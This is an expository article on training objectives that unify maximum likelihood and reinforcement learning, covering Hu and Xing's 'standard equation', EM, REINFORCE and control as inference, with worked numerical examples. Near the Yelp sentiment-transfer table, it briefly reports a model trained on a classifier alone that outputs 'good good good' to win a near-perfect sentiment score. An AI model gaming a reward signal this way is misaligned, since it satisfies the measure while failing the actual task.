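# Reward and data likelihood in one learning objective: unified and goal-conditioned views of generative modelling and reinforcement learning

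## Learning from examples and learning from reward

A generative model is a probability distribution with adjustable parameters, from which a computer can draw new sentences, images or molecules. Training usually adjusts the parameters until the model gives a collection of existing examples a high probability. In reinforcement learning, a program instead acts, receives a number that rates the action (the reward), and changes so that its later actions earn more reward on average. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) points out that the person setting up such a program must be able to rate solutions but need not know how to produce them.

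Large language models learn from both examples and reward. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, describe the usual sequence: pretraining on general text, "midtraining" on curated text, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and finally reinforcement learning on answers that the model itself generates. The stages before reinforcement learning share one objective and differ only in their data. Hu and Xing (2023), in *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning*, had already fitted learning from examples and reinforcement learning into one formula, with a data set and a reward as two kinds of "experience". Understanding that formula requires a few definitions from each field.

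### Fitting a distribution to data

Write $p_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to an output $y$. A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another. The probability of a whole response to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, which *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) has in this form:

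$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. The logarithm of this probability is the log-likelihood of the response. It turns the product into a sum, it is never above zero for discrete outputs, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Maximum likelihood means choosing $\theta$ so that the observed data get the highest possible probability. For independent examples $y_1, \dots, y_N$ that is the same as maximising the average log-likelihood $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i)$.

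A very small case makes the quantities concrete. A model can give three answers to a question, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A data set of ten examples contains 2 A, 3 B and 5 C. With natural logarithms, the average log-likelihood is

$$0.2 \ln 0.70 + 0.3 \ln 0.25 + 0.5 \ln 0.05 = -1.985.$$

About three quarters of that figure comes from C, which makes up half of the data and which the model almost never produces.

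How good could the figure get? The answer depends on the entropy of the data, $H(d) = -\sum_y d(y) \log d(y)$, where $d(y)$ is the share of $y$ in the data set. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and for three outcomes it reaches its maximum, 1.099, when they are equally likely. The ten examples have an entropy of 1.030. The second quantity needed is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

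$$\mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, p) = \sum_y d(y) \log \frac{d(y)}{p(y)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, which Ghahramani (2003), in *The EM Algorithm*, proves in a few lines. Splitting the logarithm of the fraction gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i) = -H(d) - \mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

In the example, the log-likelihood is $-1.985 = -1.030 - 0.955$, where $1.030$ is the entropy of the data and $0.955$ is the KL divergence from data to model. The entropy does not depend on the model, so raising the likelihood and lowering the KL divergence are the same task, with the same gradient. The highest attainable log-likelihood is $-1.030$, which the model reaches when it answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

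The divergence changes when the two distributions trade places. The version above, with the target first, is the forward KL. The reverse KL puts the model first, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, d)$, and equals 0.716 here. Forward KL averages over the data, so it heavily penalises a model that gives too little probability to anything the data contain. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalises producing what is rare in the data but only lightly penalises leaving things out. For example, a model that always answers C has infinite forward KL, because it gives no probability to A and B, which the data contain. Its reverse KL is only 0.693, slightly lower than the original model's. Both versions are zero when the model matches the target exactly, but if it cannot, the best fit depends on which version is minimised.

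### Hidden variables and the variational bound

Sometimes the data are incomplete. Hu and Xing give the example of clustering images, where the data set contains the images but not the cluster each belongs to. An unobserved quantity like this is called a latent variable. If $x$ is the image and $h$ is its cluster, the likelihood of the image is a sum over all possible clusters, $p_\theta(x) = \sum_h p_\theta(x, h)$. In a large model this sum usually has too many terms to compute.

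The standard way round the difficulty brings in an auxiliary distribution $q(h)$, which may be any distribution over the hidden variable. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the sum changes nothing, and the logarithm of an average is always at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log \sum_h q(h) \frac{p_\theta(x,h)}{q(h)} \;\geq\; \sum_h q(h) \log \frac{p_\theta(x,h)}{q(h)} = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x,h)] + H(q).$$

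The right-hand side, $F(q, \theta)$, is a lower bound on the log-likelihood called the variational bound. Its negative is called the variational free energy. Ghahramani shows that the gap between the log-likelihood and $F$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(q(h) \,\|\, p_\theta(h \mid x))$, the divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which is the model's distribution over the hidden variable given $x$.

Expectation-maximisation, or EM, raises $F$ in two alternating steps. The E-step holds $\theta$ fixed and sets $q$ to the posterior, which closes the gap. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and chooses $\theta$ to maximise $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x,h)]$, an ordinary maximum-likelihood problem in which $q$ has filled in the missing values. The log-likelihood can never fall in the process: after the E-step it equals $F$, the M-step can only raise $F$, and $F$ is always a lower bound on the new log-likelihood. (Hu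 and Xing work with the free energy, so their signs are the other way round. Their sentence on the E-step has "maximizes" where the step in fact minimises.)

Suppose a model assigns equal frequency to two clusters, and a certain image has probability 0.08 in the first cluster and 0.02 in the second. Then $p_\theta(x) = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$, with log-likelihood $-2.996$. If $q$ splits evenly between the clusters, $F$ is $-3.219$, which is 0.223 below the log-likelihood. Setting $q$ to the posterior, 0.8 and 0.2, makes the bound exact. If this image is the whole data set and the M-step may change only the cluster frequencies, it sets them to 0.8 and 0.2, which raises the image's probability to 0.068 and its log-likelihood to $-2.688$.

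In neural networks the posterior is often too hard to compute, so variational EM searches for $q$ within a tractable family of distributions. The bound still holds, but a gap remains between it and the likelihood, so an update can lower the likelihood. An older method, wake-sleep, replaces the KL divergence in the E-step with its reverse, which is easier to minimise. In every variant, $q$ incorporates the available information and the model is then fitted to $q$. The shared objective for data and reward keeps these separate roles for $q$ and the model.

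### Policies, rewards and the action-value function

At each step in reinforcement learning, the environment is in some state $s$, the learner takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The learner draws its actions from a distribution $p_\theta(a \mid s)$, called the policy. The usual aim is to maximize the expected total reward, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

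Many algorithms rely on the action-value function $Q$. It is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big].$$

The later actions come from the policy, so $Q$ depends on $\theta$ and changes whenever the policy changes, even if the reward rule stays the same.

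A language model is a policy over text, and its actions can be defined in two ways. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) treats the question plus the tokens so far as the state and the next token as the action. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats the complete response as one action, so each prompt involves a single decision. The two descriptions agree because the probability of a response is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the $Q$ of a token is the probability that a response continuing with that token will turn out correct.

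For the single-decision case the objective is the expected reward, the average score of outputs drawn from the model itself:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, r(y).$$

Let the three answers A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 1. The earlier model has an expected reward of $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$. Because every reward is 0 or 1, this is also the pass rate, the probability that a sampled answer is correct.

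A policy can also be trained without reward, by maximising the likelihood of recordings of someone who performs the task well. This is called behavioural cloning. Roy's derivation starts from the log-probability of a whole recording. The terms for the environment do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out, leaving the sum of $\log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the recorded actions. The method needs demonstrations, and its errors compound because a small mistake takes the learner into a situation that the recordings do not cover, where another mistake is more likely.

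### The REINFORCE gradient

To raise $J$ by gradient ascent one needs its derivative with respect to $\theta$. The reward of a given answer does not depend on the parameters; only the probabilities do. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

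The rewritten expression is again an average over the model's own outputs, so a program can estimate it by sampling answers, scoring them and averaging. This requires neither the reward's derivative nor a model of how the reward arises. The same method works for long sequences of actions, because the environment's terms drop out just as they do in behavioural cloning.

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, which uses this estimator, for networks of randomly firing units that all receive the same reward $r$. After each trial, a parameter changes by a learning rate times $(r - b)$ times the derivative of the log-probability of the unit's output, where $b$ is a baseline such as a running average of past rewards. Williams proved that the average update never points in a direction that decreases expected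 reward, and that it is exactly proportional to the gradient when all parameters share one learning rate. The baseline does not change the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled output. Williams had no theory of which baseline is best, only a general belief that comparing rewards with past ones improves learning.

The gradient of the average log-likelihood is $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim d}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)]$. It shares with the REINFORCE gradient the term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$, which is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more probable. Maximum likelihood takes a step in that direction for every example in the data set. REINFORCE does so for every answer the model has just produced, and scales the step by the reward. An answer with reward 1 has the same effect as a training example, one with reward 0 has no effect, and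 a negative reward reverses the step. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) introduces REINFORCE as training on all the generated samples "by simply weighing them by their goodness".

The three-answer model shows how much still depends on where the samples come from. Suppose its parameters are one score per answer, and it exponentiates and normalises these scores to get probabilities. The gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to the score of answer $y$ is then $d(y) - p(y)$, and the gradient of the expected reward is $p(y)\,(r(y) - J)$.

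| Answer | Model's probability | Share of data | Reward | Log-likelihood gradient | Expected-reward gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.210 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.175 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.45 | +0.035 |

Both gradients lower the score of A. The data gradient raises the score of C nine times as strongly as that of B, because the model's probability for C is furthest below the frequency of C in the data. The reward gradient raises the score of B five times as strongly as that of C, although both answers earn the same reward, because the model samples B five times as often.

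The two objectives also have different optima. A model that fits the data perfectly has an expected reward of 0.80, because it produces A at the same rate as the data, which contains two examples of it. The maximum expected reward is 1, which a model reaches by splitting all of its probability between B and C in any proportion. Every such model gives A zero probability, so its log-likelihood on the data is minus infinity.

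These differences come from the distribution over which each expectation is taken. The examples come from a fixed outside source, whereas the rewarded samples come from the model being trained, so each update changes the distribution that supplies the next batch. Roy notes that samples from an older version of the policy give a biased gradient. Reweighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier, so the plain method has to generate fresh answers after every update or every few updates, which takes a lot of computation for a large language model.

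A model is rarely rewarded for an answer it rarely gives. The data set of ten contains C five times, but ten answers drawn from the model contain no C at all with probability $0.95^{10}$, about 0.60. When this happens, REINFORCE without a baseline learns only from any B's that were drawn. Each B slightly lowers the score of C, since the probabilities must sum to one, even though C is as correct as B.

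## One objective for data and reward

The likelihood gradient and the reward gradient differ only in which samples they average over and in how much each sample counts. An auxiliary distribution $q$, like the one in expectation-maximisation, can absorb both differences. Hu and Xing (2021), in *Panoramic learning with a standardized machine learning formalism*, built a general training objective on that idea. In January 2023 Hu and Xing revised the article and gave it its present title, after the Standard Model of physics. They call the objective the "standard equation":

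$$\min_{q,\,\theta}\; -\alpha\, H(q) \;+\; \beta\, D(q, p_\theta) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[f].$$

The experience function $f$ scores how well each possible output $y$ agrees with the available information, which may be a data set, a reward or a rule. The last term therefore favours a $q$ concentrated on outputs with high $f$, while the entropy term favours a spread-out $q$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nonnegative. $D$ measures the distance between $q$ and the model and, unless stated otherwise, is the cross entropy, $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(y)]$.

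### The teacher step and the student step

The minimisation runs over $q$ and $\theta$ in turn. With $\theta$ fixed, the objective is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\big[\alpha \log q(y) - \beta \log p_\theta(y) - f(y)\big].$$

Now define a distribution

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta \log p_\theta(y) + f(y)}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the objective gives $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) - \alpha \log Z$. This is smallest at $q = q^*$. Hu and Xing call this the teacher step, and $q$ the teacher. The formula is easier to read as a product, $p_\theta(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{f(y)/\alpha}$. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ controls how much of the model's present distribution passes into the teacher, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes differences in $f$ count for more.

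The student step holds $q$ fixed. If $f$ does not depend on the model, only the divergence term contains $\theta$, and minimising it means maximising $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(y)]$, which is ordinary maximum likelihood with the teacher's distribution in place of the data. After a teacher step the objective equals $-\alpha \log Z$. A student step cannot raise it, so repeated rounds never increase the objective.

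When $\alpha = \beta$, the entropy and the cross entropy combine into $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$. The teacher then trades a higher expected $f$ against distance from the current model. (Hu and Xing give the general conversion between cross entropy and KL divergence, but their printed formula has $\log p_\theta$ in one place where it needs $\log q$.)

### Maximum likelihood with complete and with hidden data

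For a data set, Hu and Xing set $f(y) = \log d(y)$, where $d(y)$ is the share of $y$ in the data, so an output that never occurs gets minus infinity. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta$ close to zero, the model's factor $p_\theta(y)^\beta$ is nearly 1 everywhere, so the teacher is almost exactly $d$ and the student step is in effect supervised maximum likelihood. In the three-answer example, $\beta = 0.01$ gives a teacher of (0.203, 0.302, 0.495), close to the data shares. Setting $\beta$ to exactly zero would remove the model from the objective.

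Increasing $\beta$ from near 0 to 1 shifts the objective from reproducing the data distribution towards maximising a reward defined by the data. Minimising over $q$ leaves the objective $-\log \sum_y d(y)\, p_\theta(y)^{\beta}$. For small $\beta$ this is approximately $-\beta \sum_y d(y) \log p_\theta(y)$, the negative log-likelihood times a constant. At $\beta = 1$ it becomes $-\log \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, d(y)$, the negative logarithm of an expected reward, where the reward for each answer is its frequency in the data. The model that minimises it always answers C. For values in between, a model that can represent any distribution learns one proportional to $d^{1/(1-\beta)}$, which for $\beta = 0.5$ is (0.11, 0.24, 0.66).

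With $\alpha = 1$, data with a hidden part still need $\beta = 1$. Suppose the data set contains images $x$ but not their clusters $h$. Then $f(x,h) = \log d(x)$ is the same for every cluster, so the teacher's information about clusters comes only from the model. For a given image, the teacher's distribution over clusters is proportional to $p_\theta(x,h)^{\beta/\alpha}$. If an image's joint probabilities with the two clusters are 0.04 and 0.01, then $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$ give a split of 0.503 to 0.497, and the student would learn almost nothing about which cluster the image belongs to. With $\beta = 2$ the split is 0.94 to 0.06, which overstates the model's confidence. Only $\beta = \alpha$ gives the posterior, 0.8 to 0.2, which is needed to make the variational bound exact.

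Hu and Xing also need to restrict the teacher to the form $q(x,h) = d(x)\,q(h \mid x)$, which fixes its distribution over the images. The entropy of the data then cancels against the expected $f$, and the objective becomes the negative of the variational bound $F$, averaged over the data. The teacher step is the E-step and the student step is the M-step. Without the restriction, the teacher at $\beta = 1$ would weight each image by its probability under the model, as it weighted the three answers. If two images each make up half of the data and have probabilities 0.05 and 0.01, the teacher would count the first five times as heavily as the second. Hu and Xing connect this unrestricted variant with weighted forms of EM for robust clustering, which discount improbable examples on purpose.

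### The policy gradient

For reward, Hu and Xing set $f = \log Q$, the logarithm of the action-value function, and $\alpha = \beta = 1$. The teacher becomes

$$q(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)\, Q(s,a)}{Z},$$

where $p_\theta(s,a)$ is the probability of the starting state times the policy's probability of the action. $Z$ is therefore the expected return. The student does not fit this teacher completely. It takes one gradient step from the current parameters, and because $Q$ depends on the policy, the gradient has two terms:

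$$\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_q[\nabla_\theta \log Q] = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{s,a}\big(Q\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta + p_\theta\,\nabla_\theta Q\big) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{s,a} p_\theta\, Q.$$

The last expression is the gradient of the expected return, divided by the expected return.

The second term, $p\,\nabla Q$, accounts for improvement in later decisions. Suppose a model picks one of two methods, each with probability 0.5, and then carries it out, reaching the right answer 60% of the time with one method and 20% with the other. The two choices then have values $Q$ of 0.6 and 0.2. The term $Q\,\nabla p$ at the starting state moves the model towards the better method, but on its own it could never raise the pass rate above 0.6. The term $p\,\nabla Q$ covers improvement in carrying out the methods. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result of reinforcement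 learning, expands $\nabla Q$ into terms of the form $Q\,\nabla p$ at the later states, weighted by how often the policy visits them. This gives the usual policy gradient, up to the factor $1/Z$.

If the complete answer counts as one action, the reward does not depend on $\theta$ and the second term vanishes. The data and reward cases then use the same update rule and differ only in the teacher $q$. In the three-answer model, when the parameters are one score per answer, the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta]$ with respect to the score of $y$ is $q(y) - p_\theta(y)$ for any teacher. For the data teacher, this is the log-likelihood gradient, as before. For the reward teacher, it is $(-0.70, +0.58, +0.12)$, which is the expected-reward gradient divided by the model's expected reward of 0.30.

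| Experience | Weights | Teacher: A | Teacher: B | Teacher: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data shares (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | $\alpha = 1$, $\beta \approx 0$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Rewards (0, 1, 1) | $\alpha = \beta = 1$ | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Same rewards, model's B and C exchanged | $\alpha = \beta = 1$ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Data and rewards, scores added | $\alpha = 1$, $\beta \approx 0$ | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

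The reward teacher gives A zero probability because A earns no reward. It makes B five times as likely as C, but this ratio comes entirely from the model, so swapping the model's probabilities for B and C would also swap them in the teacher. Once the student matches this teacher, its expected reward is 1 and another round produces the same teacher, so the ratio stays at five to one. A reward of this kind determines which answers are acceptable, while a data set also determines how often each answer should appear, including, in this case, a wrong answer that should appear a fifth of the time.

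### What the logarithm of a reward requires

Only positive rewards have a logarithm. A reward of zero is harmless as long as some answer earns more, since the teacher gives it no probability, but a negative return leaves the logarithm undefined, and a model that never earns anything has $Z = 0$ and no teacher. *Efficient Inference in Markov Control Problems* (2012), which defines the same reward-weighted distribution over whole paths of states and actions, assumes non-negative rewards "without loss of generality". That is true of the best policy, since adding a constant to every reward of a single decision leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it does change the teacher. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 2 instead of 0, 1 and 1, the teacher becomes (0.54, 0.38, 0.08), and after a complete round of training the model still answers A more than half the time. The first gradient step has the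 same direction as before but less than a quarter of the length. Setting $f$, in effect, to $Q$ divided by a temperature removes the restriction on the reward's sign, because an exponential is always positive.

Xu (2025), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applies the $\log Q$ teacher to language models and shows both what it offers and where practice leaves it. For non-negative rewards, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected reward $J$:

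$$\log J(\theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(y) + \log r(y) - \log q(y)].$$

The gap is the divergence from $q$ to the reward teacher, so the argument for EM carries over. If the teacher step is exact, any student step that does not lower the bound cannot lower the expected reward. The teacher stays fixed during the student step, so the student can be updated several times on one batch of answers without the probability ratios that the plain policy gradient needs.

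Xu's working algorithm nevertheless changes the rewards in ways that the guarantee does not cover. It standardises the rewards in a batch, maps them to values between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, and then subtracts the batch average. If three of ten answers are correct, each correct answer gets weight $+0.34$ and each wrong one $-0.14$. A teacher distribution cannot have negative entries, so these weights do not come from any teacher. The objective also no longer has an upper limit, because it increases indefinitely as the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero.

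The method works despite this. Xu compared it with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models that does use clipped probability ratios. The comparison used four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). With the 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 0.888 against GRPO's 0.867 on GSM8K and 0.742 against 0.730 on MATH. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it was slightly ahead on GSM8K and slightly behind on MATH (0.808 against 0.816). The largest gap, 0.918 against 0.004, came from a setting where GRPO failed to learn, which suggests a bad configuration more than a better objective. On this evidence, the EM form performs about as well as GRPO and is simpler, though the tested algorithm is a hybrid of EM and REINFORCE.

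The negative weights do something that the pure form leaves out. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, point out that EM-style methods raise the likelihood of successes and ignore failures. Take rewards of 0 and 1 and a batch of answers from a fixed older model: the wrong answers get zero weight, and training discards them. Yet the exact objective can equally be written in terms of failures. In the three-answer example,

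$$0.25 \ln p_B + 0.05 \ln p_C = \big(0.70 \ln p_A + 0.25 \ln p_B + 0.05 \ln p_C\big) - 0.70 \ln p_A.$$

The bracket measures closeness to the old model, and the last term lowers the probability of the wrong answer. Abdolmaleki and colleagues turn this identity into a training method that raises the likelihood of good outputs, lowers that of bad ones, and penalises distance from the old model. In their experiments, the method needs the penalty to learn from failures alone, but not to learn from successes alone. This is because only the bracket in the identity stops the last term from growing without limit.

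### How much the equation excludes

Hu and Xing list seventeen known algorithms as settings of $f$, $D$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from maximum likelihood to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a classifier that tries to tell its outputs from real data. The length of that list is weaker evidence for the framework than it looks. For any target distribution $t(y)$, even one built by a foolish procedure, setting $\alpha = 1$, $\beta \approx 0$ and $f = \log t$ makes the teacher equal to $t$. Every method that constructs a target and fits a model to it by likelihood is therefore a special case by definition. Letting $f$ depend on the model, as $\log Q$ does, and letting $D$ be any divergence allows still more methods to fit.

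The dependence of $f$ on the model matters most when comparing data with reward. When $f$ is fixed before training, the student step is a likelihood fit and the descent argument holds. When $f = \log Q$ over several decisions, $f$ changes with the model, and the gradient needs the extra term, which fitting the model to the teacher alone would omit. Hu and Xing use $f$ for both cases and mark the dependence with a superscript $\theta$, which they drop where they see no ambiguity.

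Other general forms cover some of the same algorithms. *Probability Functional Descent* (Chu, Blanchet and Glynn, 2019) derives GANs, variational inference and actor-critic reinforcement learning (which trains a policy together with an estimate of its value) from a single procedure. The procedure treats the loss as a function of a whole probability distribution, works out how the loss would change if a little probability moved to each point, and shifts the distribution towards the points that lower it. It needs no experience function. Since more than one framework can cover many algorithms, such coverage does not show that a particular equation is the right one. Hu and Xing suggest using the procedure to find the teacher when $D$ is a divergence without a closed-form solution.

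For language models, some researchers unify at the level of the gradient instead. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) writes a generic update as an average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ over the tokens of sampled responses, each multiplied by a weight. Methods differ in where the responses come from and how the reward rule and a reference model determine the weights. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the product

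$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\hat{A}\;\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability, $\hat{A}$ estimates how good the output is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a probability to divide by, and the indicator switches off updates judged unstable. With $\hat{A} = 1$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equal to the model's current probability, the product reduces to $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the likelihood gradient. These forms are permissive too. By the chain rule, any loss calculated from the log-probabilities of tokens has a gradient that is a weighted sum of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. Their use lies in making the weights comparable between methods, and they do not include a teacher, so they give no account of which distribution a method is aiming at.

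The standard equation has definite consequences when its parts are restricted. With cross entropy and a fixed $f$, it gives the target distribution explicitly, and the three-answer table follows from it. This form also excludes any method with negative weights, such as Xu's algorithm after the batch average is subtracted.

### The case for using it in design

Hu and Xing's own argument is mainly practical. Someone with a new problem would choose which information to use, write each piece as an experience function and add the functions with weights, $f = \sum_i \lambda_i f_i$, instead of inventing a new training procedure. An experience function can represent a rule as well as data or reward. In one of their examples, a classifier labels sentences as positive or negative, and the rule is that the part after "but" determines the label of a sentence of the form "A but B". If the rule scores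 "positive" at 1 and "negative" at 0 for some sentence, and the classifier is undecided between them, then with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the teacher assigns "positive" a probability of 0.73.

Because the teacher exponentiates $f$, adding scores multiplies their effects. The last row of the table adds the data score to the logarithm of the reward, and the resulting teacher contains only the correct answers, in the proportions in which they appear in the data. The plain data score is minus infinity for every output outside the data set, so a rewarded answer missing from the data gets zero probability, however large its reward. Combining the data score with other scores in a single teacher therefore requires softening it, for example by giving credit to near matches. The alternative is a separate loss for the data.

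Hu and Xing's worked example is rewriting Yelp restaurant reviews to flip the sentiment and keep the rest the same. No data set pairs such sentences, so they instead combine a pretrained sentiment classifier, a pretrained language model that scores fluency, and the task of reproducing a sentence when its sentiment should stay unchanged.

| Training signal | Sentiment correct | Overlap with the original (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
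|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier specialised method | 79.5% | 12.4 | 51.4 |
| Classifier only | 99.6% | 1.2 | 259.2 |
| Classifier and reproduction | 87.7% | 65.6 | 177.7 |
| All three | 91.2% | 57.8 | 53.95 |

With the classifier alone, the model turned a complaint about dry food into "good good good", which gets a nearly perfect sentiment score. Adding the other two signals fixes most of this problem. Hu and Xing conclude that the full combination is best overall. It is the only row without a bad score, although it isn't the best in any of the three columns. The experiments come from papers published in 2017 and 2018, before the standard equation, so they illustrate the approach better than they test whether the equation is a useful guide.

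A second argument for the shared form is that it helps methods move between fields. If a reward and a constraint are both experience functions, then techniques for learning a reward from demonstrations should also work for learning a constraint, and Hu and Xing report doing this in image generation, GAN training and the weighting of data. In one case, a model redraws a photographed person in a new pose. A fixed constraint from a pretrained program that recognises body parts did not improve the pictures, but adjusting the constraint together with the model did, judging by the sample images they show. This is better support for the shared form than the list of recovered algorithms, because the transfer it suggested could have failed.

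Hu made the same case in a June 2023 talk, arguing that text alone is too narrow a source of experience. (The slides swap $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in Hu and Xing's equation.) Hu's example was a story in which Mary moves a book from a desk to a sofa. ChatGPT placed the book on the desk, while a smaller language model with added training in a simulated physical environment placed it on the sofa. One exchange with a chatbot of that time is weak evidence about which kinds of experience a model needs.

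Writing a problem in the standard form does not solve it. Hu and Xing say it is unclear whether one optimisation method could handle every setting of the equation, and the closed-form teacher exists only for convenient choices of $D$. They add that more experience may not improve a model, because sources can be noisy or contradict each other, and they leave open what would guarantee an improvement.

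## Treating high reward as something observed

The standard equation turns a reward into a teacher distribution by exponentiating a score, but it comes with no justification for using the exponential. An older line of work, known as control as inference or planning as inference, derives the exponential from a probability model. The model includes a yes-or-no event, roughly "this output was good", which is more probable when the reward is higher. Learning from reward then means treating this event as observed and inferring which output probably led to it, which is maximum likelihood with a hidden variable.

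### The optimality variable and its bound

Let $o = 1$ mean that the output was good. Its probability given the output is

$$p(o=1 \mid y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - r_{\max}}{\rho}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and the temperature $\rho$ is a positive number. Subtracting $r_{\max}$ keeps the probability at or below 1. It only multiplies every probability by the same constant, so most authors leave it out and write that $p(o=1)$ is proportional to $\exp(r/\rho)$. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, the tutorial that most later work cites, calls $o$ the optimality variable and grants that its definition may look "peculiar and arbitrary". The exponential has one convenient property. When a task has several steps, each with its own variable, the probabilities of the separate events multiply and the rewards add up in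 the exponent.

Now pretend that $o = 1$ is an observation and that the output $y$ is hidden. Jensen's inequality gives the same kind of bound as for hidden clusters:

$$\log p_\theta(o=1) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_\theta(y) + \log p(o=1 \mid y) - \log q(y)\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r] - r_{\max}}{\rho} - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The gap is the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior $p_\theta(y \mid o=1)$. This posterior is $p_\theta(y)\exp(r(y)/\rho)$, normalized over all outputs. Hu and Xing's teacher is the same distribution when $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $f = r/\rho$. The two uses of EM correspond as follows.

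| | Images with hidden clusters | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as observed | image $x$ | $o = 1$ |
| Hidden | cluster $h$ | output $y$ |
| Prior over the hidden part | cluster frequencies $p_\theta(h)$ | the model $p_\theta(y)$ |
| Likelihood of the observation | $p_\theta(x \mid h)$ | $\exp((r(y) - r_{\max})/\rho)$ |
| E-step | $q = p_\theta(h \mid x)$ | $q = p_\theta(y \mid o=1)$ |
| M-step | maximise $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x,h)]$ | maximise $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(y)]$ |

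The match is weakest in the fourth row. In clustering, the M-step also learns what the images in each cluster look like. With reward, whoever set up the task has fixed the likelihood, so training can move probability between outputs but cannot correct a mistaken reward.

Suppose again that the three-answer model is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and only B and C are rewarded. With $\rho = 1$, the event $o = 1$ has probability $e^{-1} = 0.37$ after A and 1 after B or C, so its overall probability is 0.56, and the log of that is $-0.584$. The bound is $-0.70$ if $q$ is the model, and equals the log-probability, $-0.584$, if $q$ is the posterior, (0.46, 0.45, 0.09). A still has nearly half the posterior probability because, at this temperature, a reward difference of 1 changes the probability of $o = 1$ only by a factor of $e$. As $\rho$ goes to 0, the posterior becomes (0, 0.83, 0.17), which is the model's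 distribution restricted to the rewarded answers.

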